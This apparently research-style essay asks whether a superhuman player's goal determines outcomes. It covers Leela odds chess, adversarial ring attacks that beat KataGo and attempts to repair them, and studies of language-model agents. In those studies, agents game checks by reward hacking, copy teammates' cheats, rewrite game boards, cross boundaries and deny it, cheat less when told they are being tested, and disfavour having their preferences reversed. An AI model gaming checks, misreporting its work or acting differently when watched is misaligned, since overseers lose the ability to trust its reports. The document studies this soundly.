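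The amateur titotal beat one superhuman program nine times out of ten, but it looks as if titotal would have lost about as often to Leela Chess Zero's queen-odds bot from the same starting position. In late 2024 the Leela project estimated the bot's rating at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. titotal was rated 1600 for longer games on Lichess. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the bot would have an expected score of 91% against titotal even at the bottom of its range. Nobody played that match, and titotal might have done better with unlimited time.

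### The bots against masters

In March 2024 David Navara, a grandmaster rated 2688, won the first well-known match against the bot, beating an early version 7–3 at knight odds. Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara played through more than 250 of the bot's games and gave himself five rules: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses, and watch the clock.

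Later versions were much harder to beat. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reported on sixteen games of blitz, or fast chess, at knight odds against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world. Nakamura won only the first game. A few weeks later he tried rook odds and lost again.

The strictest test was a tournament with prize money in Israel on 29 November 2025, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*. Each human player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve opponents at once on a single graphics card. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2166, which gave it a *performance rating* of 2321, the rating at which a player would expect that score against that field. Many of the opponents were teenagers or in their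 early twenties, and were probably better than their ratings. Everyone who beat Leela played with an accuracy of at least 97%, measured by comparing their moves with Stockfish's, and some people lost with 90% or more.

In March 2026 the organisers offered $300 to the first titled player who could come out ahead over thirty consecutive blitz games against a bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, when most players had three minutes for the whole game. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, but masters and grandmasters still played more than 400 further games before Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, won the challenge. He had lost more games than he won on his first day, and nobody else reached an even score. On 21 March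 a new challenge opened, with Leela giving up both knights.

| When | Leela gave up | Time for each human | Opponent | Leela's share of the points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Knight | 5 min + 3 s a move, later less | Navara | 30% of 10 games | Sadler |
| Late 2024 | Knight | 15 min + 10 s | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 83% of 18 | Marcogio9 |
| By May 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Others in the world's top 50 | 96% of 80 | Kaufman |
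| May 2025 | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 88% of 16 | Kaufman |
| Mid-2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | Nakamura | 68% of 14 | Kaufman |
| 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the top 50 | 75% of 59 | Leela Chess Zero |
| November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | Jerusalem field | 71% of 31 | Leela Chess Zero |
| March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Xiong | 41% of 34 | Leela Chess Zero |

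### What more time does for the human

Leela moves quickly whatever the time limit, so a longer game mostly helps the human, as the two large samples at rook odds show. Against grandmasters from the top 50 in blitz, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, a performance rating of 2909. In Jerusalem, where the humans had far more time, its performance rating was 2321.

Leela Chess Zero attributes this gap of about 600 points to the quality of human play at the two speeds, and notes that the usual estimate is nearer 500. But part of the gap may come from the choice of opponents. Leela's performance in Jerusalem rose to 2417 against titled players, which would leave a gap of about 490. The organisers attribute this rise to the bot playing as if its opponent were good enough to score half the points, so that it readily allows an early draw by repetition when the opening goes badly. Weaker players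 accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and sometimes lose.

Small changes in the time limit can also affect results. Navara easily won his first two games with five minutes plus three seconds a move. He then shortened the limit to give Leela a better chance, and both his losses came after that. In the queen-for-knight challenge, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so one extra second per move added at least 70 seconds, or nearly 40%, to an allowance of 180 seconds.

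A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a human with a winning position has a 1% chance of a serious error on each move. Over 70 moves, the chance of at least one such error is

1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 51%.

If more thinking time cuts the risk per move to 0.3%, the total risk falls to 19%. If the human keeps the 1% risk per move but exchanges enough pieces to finish in 30 moves, the total falls to 26%. Leela's style raises the total risk, because complicated positions increase the risk per move and closed positions make the game longer.

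One forum user objected that blitz results prove nothing, because anyone can overlook something obvious at that speed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as a typical 2200-rated player with thirty, and that for slow games one can subtract several hundred points from the bot's rating. He agreed that at full queen odds a human usually has to make a fairly obvious blunder to lose. Another participant pointed out that at those odds the bots cannot even draw unless the human makes a mistake.

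### Changing the result without changing the goal

Leela played to win in all of these games, yet its share of the points ranged from 30% to 96%. Nakamura scored 12% when Leela started without a knight and 32% when it started without a rook. Kaufman thought ten minutes plus five seconds a move would have made the knight-odds match about even for him. The humans could also improve their chances by preparing. Navara had his five rules, and Xiong said he had learned a lot from playing very fast games against the queen-odds bot.

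People can influence what a superhuman player achieves by choosing its resources, its opponent and the time that opponent has to think. This counts against the strong version of the leverage claim, that setting the goal is the only means of control. But the organisers had two advantages that may not exist elsewhere. Losing a blitz game does almost no harm, so they could keep adjusting the terms until somebody beat Leela. Leela also could do nothing during a game to change the clock or the next opponent's advantage, whereas an agent acting in the world might acquire what people had withheld from it.

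### How large a handicap skill can overcome

When choosing a handicap in advance, experienced players have often underestimated how much is enough. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, it seemed obvious for decades that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. After Jerusalem, the project estimated that an opponent would need a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. Nakamura had also expected the extra rook to help him more than it did.

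The bots improved quickly while the handicaps stayed the same. Navara took 70% of the points at knight odds in March 2024. Fourteen months later, other players from the world's top 50 had taken 4% in 80 games, so anyone who had concluded from Navara's win that a knight was enough would have been badly wrong. Better hardware can't explain the improvement, since Navara's opponent ran on four powerful graphics cards and the later bots run on Kaufman's home computers. The bots kept improving, and in December 2025 Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* announced a queen-odds network that had gained about 50 rating points in tests against other programs.

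*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which plots the bot's online results for many combinations of missing pieces, suggests that Leela might improve further by studying a particular opponent's past games and aiming for that person's likely mistakes. At present it relies on a model of human players in general. The same post warns that the online results probably overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, and people who face a fast opponent tend to play fast themselves. The Jerusalem games are better evidence because the players had plenty of time and were playing for money.

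The experts were right that a large enough handicap defeats the bot, but they misjudged how large it has to be. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess, played Leela with its bishops and knights removed. They reached a stalemate once in the first nine games and then won. They did it by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that they could check each one for danger.

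### The objection that the world is not a chessboard

Odds games may be weak evidence about a real conflict, because chess has fixed rules, nothing is hidden, and neither side can invent a new piece. titotal accepted much of this objection, granting that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side, and that the experiment doesn't show what would count as an extra queen in a conflict with an AI. But titotal also thought humanity might begin with a far greater material advantage than any chess player.

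Other differences favour the humans. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and humans who use AI systems for short-term tasks. Odds chess forbids this kind of help. A player with an extra rook and Stockfish's advice would hardly ever lose, and the organisers of the Leela challenges refused to pay anyone they suspected of consulting an engine. Barak and Edelman also argue that the world is too chaotic for very long plans to be useful, so being much better at planning would help less than it does in chess.

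These differences are good reasons not to apply the numbers from odds games to a conflict between humanity and an AI. Nobody can convert a rook into soldiers or computers, so Leela's results don't show that an AI would overcome humanity's advantages, and titotal's don't show that it would fail. But people usually support the claim that a superintelligence would get its way with a chess example, and anyone who cites Stockfish's certain victory can't then dismiss odds games as only chess. That certainty depends on equal armies, so a forecast about the world needs its own estimate of how the two sides start. The chess record is a reason to make that estimate cautiously, because grandmasters misjudged the value of a starting advantage in a game they had studied all their lives.

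## KataGo: a superhuman player beaten by a weaker one

KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human, has lost thousands of games to an opponent that most amateurs can beat. Those games began from the ordinary starting position, whereas Leela's human opponents needed extra pieces or time to have a chance.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores how the game might continue, adding one position at each step. With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

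### An opponent trained on one victim

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could only make legal moves. It could not see the numbers inside KataGo's network, but it could query the network for its move in any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can.

The attacker resembled KataGo in design, with two main differences. It learned from games against KataGo instead of against itself, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing at random and would have lost almost every game to the full-strength program, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

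A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker built by Wang and colleagues exploited this rule. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by luring it into passing while it was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. This looked like a technicality because a human might also have passed there, considering the game already won, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the new version.

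The second attacker wins by capturing a connected ring of KataGo's stones. It leaves a small group of its own stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would, but for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. Often that estimate drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

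This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker used only 600 steps and gained nothing from more, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

One of the researchers, the Go expert Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs, including some whose networks are not public.

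### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps. But after about 50% more training, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

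In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first three rows of the table give results from Wang and colleagues, and the rest give results from this paper. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker with that used to train the network it attacked.

| KataGo's defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost |
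|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Losing positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Losing positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Losing positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Losing positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Losing positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds against new attackers | 512 | 81% | 5% |
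| Nine rounds against new attackers | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The attacker that won 91% of games used a new trick that doesn't involve a ring. It steers KataGo into giving away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the capture would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids. As a result, a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and giving away the stones would have been pointless even without the rule. The trick works less well when KataGo searches more deeply, whereas new versions of the ring attack still succeeded at 65,536 search steps.

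For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final network lost only a few percent of its games to attackers it had trained against, but it lost 59% to the last attacker, which it had not faced in training. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the network, won 81% of games at 512 steps. The defence had some effect, since this attacker won only 4% at 4,096 steps.

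The third defence tested an explanation for the flaw. KataGo's network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that it learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search it played at about the level of top professionals, but a ring attacker still beat it in 78% of games. The attacker's training compute was high relative to the new network's because the new network had received little training.

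Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. If both sides overestimate the safety of a ring, neither has a reason to attack one, so the games seldom reveal the mistake. An opponent that doesn't make the same mistake can exploit it immediately.

### Where the matter stands in 2026

An outside contributor known as hzy, working with the company ZhiziGo, provided stronger KataGo networks in March and April 2026. Nobody appears to have published an attack on them. Their ratings don't show whether the flaw remains, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. KataGo's developers include a variety of networks in these games to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but none were trained to exploit a particular weakness.

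The attacks may still work. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream in August that people could beat top programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them a nine-stone handicap. He presented no games against a particular version, so his claim is weak evidence about the newest networks.

A match in July 2026 shows how hard it is to beat KataGo by ordinary means. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He lost the first game heavily but won the next two, the last by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He had five hours for each game, while KataGo had twenty seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes his winning plan in the second game as shrinking the contested area early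 and then protecting his lead. Shin needed a two-stone handicap to win, whereas Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo after giving it nine stones.

In the arms race, finding attacks took eighteen times as much computing as defending against them, which limited how many attacks KataGo could learn from. Two other papers from 2025 may help with repairs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster way to find situations that an agent handles badly, without training an opponent. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that, in small games, training players against opponents that looked for their weaknesses made the players harder to exploit. Neither result shows that KataGo can be made safe from new attackers.

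### Stronger than whom?

The ring attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and most amateurs beat the attacker. These players can't be ranked so that each one beats everyone below, though people usually talk about strength as if they could. "Usually beats" need not be *transitive*, even when the players are very good. A transitive relation carries over in a chain, as height does: if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, Ann is taller than Carol.

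Elo ratings cannot represent such a circle, because they give each player a single number. By the Elo formula, a win rate of 97.3% implies a rating gap of

400 × log₁₀(0.973 ÷ 0.027) ≈ 623 points.

No three ratings can fit these results, because the attacker would have to be rated 623 points above KataGo, KataGo far above the amateur, and the amateur above the attacker.

The repaired programs form a circle too. The network from the nine-round arms race resists the original attacker, the original attacker beats the original KataGo, and the original KataGo won 66% of its games against the repaired network. The repair made KataGo better against one opponent and worse against another, so which version is stronger depends on the opponent.

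Wang and colleagues had two reasons to think that a program so far above human level might have no easily exploited weakness. Earlier research had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A is more likely to beat C. Self-play, in an idealised form, also leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

To predict the outcome, a forecaster therefore needs to know how the opponent is chosen, because a win rate is only an average over past opponents. Suppose a program always beats 999 of 1,000 possible opponents and always loses to the other one. A forecast of 99.9% is right for an opponent picked at random. But if an attacker can study the program and choose the one opponent that beats it, the forecast should be zero.

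Before the attack, this distinction hardly mattered in practice. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. Anyone who bet on KataGo against a human in those years would have won almost every time. That bet became a bad one against people who had learned the ring attack, although KataGo's goal and its skill at ordinary Go had not changed.

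KataGo's own estimate of who would win would not have helped either. That estimate usually predicts the result very well, but the attack works by leading KataGo into positions where it is wrong.

### Would a more general intelligence adapt?

A defender of the outcome claim can reply that KataGo is a narrow program, and that a more general intelligence would notice it was losing and change its play. This reply has some merit. KataGo's network stays fixed during play, so it can lose to the same trick a hundred times without learning to avoid it. A person would probably start avoiding rings after a few defeats. Amateurs can also defend against the known attacks almost every time, which suggests that avoiding this mistake doesn't take much skill.

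Within a single game, though, the hard part is noticing the problem. KataGo keeps playing normally because it evaluates the position as winning, and any agent needs some sign of trouble before it can respond. More search helps only slowly. Increasing it from 4,096 steps to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, reduced the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the disaster until it is too far ahead for the network to foresee. A more general agent might check its judgement by a different method, but that would help only if the second method didn't share the blind spot.

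Adapting between games is more promising. Training quickly protected KataGo against any attacker that stayed the same, and took much less computation than finding the attack. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while the attacker is still learning. The attackers also needed a great many games against a copy of KataGo that didn't change, and people facing a new and secretive AI might not have one. But KataGo could lose games without lasting harm and learn from them, while an agent that can lose everything in one encounter has to find the flaw before its opponent does.

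Further experiments could show how strong the reply is. A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have one or two bugs that training can remove, or it might have so many misjudgements that a new attacker can always find another. Training fresh attackers against the 2026 networks would help to tell these possibilities apart. The first would be favoured if the compute needed for a successful attack rose steeply with each repair. The results up to May 2024 show no such rise. At 4,096 steps, attackers won 47%, then 65%, then 75% of games against successive versions, and the last of these attackers used the least relative compute.

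A more direct test would let both sides keep learning throughout a long match. If KataGo still lost often to newly discovered tricks, the ability to adapt would not be enough to protect it. If its losses became rare while attacking it took more and more effort, the reply would be right, at least for Go.

Neither result would settle the question for agents outside games. Tseng and colleagues offer a useful standard for such agents. An agent fails it if an ordinarily skilled person, taking over at certain moments without hindsight, would consistently do much better. Researchers could look for such moments by putting general agents in situations designed to mislead them. KataGo fails this standard whenever it ignores the threatened ring, even though it would beat the same person in almost any normal game.

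## Language-model agents: is there a goal, and does it settle the result?

KataGo was still playing to win when it lost to the ring attack. Its goal was known because the rules of Go define a win and its developers trained it to get one. A language-model agent's goal, if it has one, is harder to identify. The agent's core is a neural network that developers train first to continue text and then, with examples and rewards, to carry out people's requests. A program gives the network a task, then runs the commands it writes and shows it the results until the task is finished. Unlike the designs for a seed AI, the network has no separate part that specifies a goal, so a forecaster has to work out from its behaviour whether it has one.

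### Wrong in the same way, or wrong at random

An agent that steadily pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way each time, so somebody who watched it for long enough could learn to predict its failures. An agent with no stable goal would fail in one way today and another tomorrow. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this difference to study language models. They usually gave a model the same task at least thirty times, compared the results, and split its error into two parts:

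error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the separate results scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

It is 0 if every attempt makes the same error, and 1 if the attempts vary but are right on average.

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, which then has to pass four tests. One model always passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. A second model also fails one test per attempt, but it is equally likely to be any of the four. If a failed test counts as an error of 1 and a passed test as 0, both models have an average error of 0.25. The first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model passes each test 75% of the time, which is 0.25 short of perfect. Its bias²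 is therefore 0.25² = 0.0625, its variance is the remaining 0.1875, and its error-incoherence is

0.1875 ÷ 0.25 = 75%.

Hägele and colleagues scored agents this way on SWE-bench, a set of reported faults in real software. They also used questions about safety and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, where they compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it answered differently nearly every time. The other main models were o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. All of them date from 2025 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

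In every setting, the errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. Both groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were more scattered.

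*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer reasoning might lead anyone, not just these models, to make more varied mistakes. For many questions, a short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a long one can make almost any of them look plausible. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how the models work inside, but it matters less to a forecaster, who needs to know only that failures on long tasks are hard to predict.

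Averaging several answers to the same question gives a more consistent result, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of answers. But an agent that has already deleted a file or sent an email can't average that action with others it might have taken.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more coherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or slightly less coherent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

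### More incoherent and more reliable

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as models become more predictable. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.20, half of it from variance, and a large model has an error of 0.01, nine-tenths of it from variance. Error-incoherence is 50% for the small model and 90% for the large one, but variance is 0.10 for the small model and only 0.009 for the large one. A forecaster should therefore be far more confident about the large model's result on a task.

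RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, makes this point with the example of a model that has very little variance and even less bias. Such a model would count as almost completely incoherent, and RobertM asked why that should reassure anyone that it would not coherently pursue a harmful goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that this would still be a much better position, since any wrong goal would at least differ between copies of the model. Sohl-Dickstein also expected smarter models to act more like optimisers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve; the study concerns only the cases in which they fail to achieve those outcomes.

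This limits the study's value as evidence about the outcome claim. A forecast that a capable agent will achieve its goal depends mainly on how often the agent fails, which error-incoherence is designed to exclude. The measure is more useful to someone who already expects a failure and wants to know what kind it will be.

Even then, a consistent failure may not come from a goal. The model that always fails the fourth test may be pursuing something else, or it may lack the skill to pass. RobertM raised this problem about the bowl experiment, where the smaller networks had a large bias because they could not follow the procedure, not because they were aiming at a different point.

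RobertM also thought that larger models were equally or more coherent in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and defended the more modest conclusion, which the evidence supports, that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent. In the comments on RobertM's post, a co-author of the paper conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post to clarify that they had measured only the make-up of the errors. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even this measurement combines failures with different causes and remedies.

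An agent can also be very capable without having a single purpose. A commenter on RobertM's post thought Google was probably less coherent as a large company than when it had fewer than ten employees, though obviously more capable. Someone who had foreseen the growth of Google's abilities would still have struggled to name one goal that explained how it used them.

### Consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals by asking language models to choose between possible events. They wrote 500 descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each of 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world it preferred. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

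If the choices are consistent, a utility function can summarise them. Real choices vary a little, so instead of a single score Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average value, μ, and a spread, σ. Their formula for the chance that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If x has an average value of 1, y has 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the number in brackets is 1.41 and the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

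The formula fitted larger models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles in the models' preferences, like those that send Omohundro's traveller driving in circles. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. They then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

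This is good evidence that the models' answers follow a stable pattern, which nobody had chosen. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones, although it might deny this if asked directly. Larger models also placed less value on futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, much as Gandhi refuses the pill. Mazeika and colleagues added that this did not show current models actively resisting such changes.

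A goal should predict what an agent works towards, as well as how it answers questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first reproduced the earlier result, with fitted utilities correctly predicting 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking. Then they gave each model writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome ranked high in the model's own preferences in one version of the task and low in the other. Three language models judged the two texts without knowing which version each came from.

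| What Zhou and Ackerman varied | Text the figure refers to | Share of comparisons it won |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome the sponsor would fund | The one written for a preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | The one written after the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | The one by the "world-class" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause or no stated cause | The one written for the harmful cause | 40.5% |

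A 50% share is chance level, so the models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse, and that the judges could tell. The last row also shows that a stated consequence can affect how well they write.

The models may still have had a goal in these tasks, which might have been to do the job whatever the sponsor funded. A conscientious translator does equally good work for a client she admires and one she finds dull, because she is trying to translate well. But the result shows that the ranking Mazeika and colleagues found is a poor guide to what a model will put effort into, and a forecaster who treated it as the model's goal would have made wrong predictions here.

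Watching what a model does is a better way to learn its preferences than asking it. In the experiments in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions much better than the preferences the models stated.

Even an agent whose only goal is to serve its user may lack a single target. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one lamp and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would make an exchange fair. The models' judgements were so inconsistent in this way that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. These were estimates of other people's wishes,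 so they are weak evidence about the models' own goals. But the inconsistency matters when an agent shops for somebody, because what it buys may depend on how it frames the question.

### A goal that depends on the company

Preferences can be consistent within one set of questions and still change with the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. *Reward hacking* means passing an automatic check by cheating instead of doing the task. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid varied its contents.

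Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

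Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which fits copying whatever is in the record better than it fits a stable goal of getting their work accepted. Such a goal could explain why they copied a teammate's successful cheat, since the success would have taught them a way to get accepted, much as people start padding their expenses after seeing colleagues get away with it. But the label "rejected" should have taught them that the cheat would fail.

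Whichever explanation is right, predicting what the model would do required knowing what its teammates had done, as well as knowing the model and its instructions. KataGo's win rate posed a similar problem because it depended on the opponent, but here the surroundings changed what the agent was apparently trying to do, not just how well it did it.

### The goal in the instructions

Even a stable goal may not be the one the developer or user specified. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes *specification gaming* as a system finding an unexpected way to satisfy its stated objective while violating what people intended. Many writers use the term interchangeably with reward hacking.

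*Winning at All Cost* (2025) contains simple examples from noughts and crosses. OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes decided to rewrite the board so that its marks were already in a winning position, instead of playing for a win. In another run, a model proposed changing the program so that a full board counted as its win. Arbital's imaginary player had to build a radio out of transistors to act outside the game, but these models only had to edit some text. Someone could have correctly forecast that the model would end with a recorded win, but would have been wrong to expect it to play noughts and crosses well.

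The models differ greatly in how often they do such things. The AI security company Gray Swan keeps a public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each one's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

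| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the tasks alone can't explain a range this wide. Two agents given the same request may pursue different things because their developers trained them differently. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing how the model has behaved before, as well as what the user asked for.

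An average cheating rate doesn't show whether the cheating comes from a stable goal. Suppose one model always cheats in half of the scenarios and never in the others, while a second model cheats half the time in every scenario. Both have a cheating rate of 50%. If a run with cheating counts as an error of 1 and an honest run as 0, the first model's error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second model has a bias² of 0.5² = 0.25 and a variance of 0.25 in each scenario, so its error-incoherence is 50%. The first model might have a consistent goal, such as passing the check whenever cheating is easier than working, but nobody could predict whether the second would cheat in its next run.

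Agents also cheat when nobody has suggested it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute's figures are minimum estimates because it used another language model to look for cheating, and that model may have missed some cases.

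Some of these rates may reflect how a model behaves when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it, and the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1.

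This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice called it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate could mean that a model is honest or that it behaves honestly when it thinks somebody is measuring. We would forecast the same behavior on the next test in either case, but different behavior in ordinary use. peralice also found that the numbers Fable 5.2 gave when describing its solutions sometimes differed slightly from those in its code, which made the solutions look honest at first reading. So an inspector can't find out which explanation is right by asking the model to explain its work.

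A hidden goal is a less fundamental problem for the outcome claim than having no goal at all. If an agent reliably tried to pass whatever check it faced, someone who knew this could predict good work where the check was strict and cheating where it was lax. But they would have to infer the goal from evidence about the agent rather than from the user's request.

### Free space and a missing file

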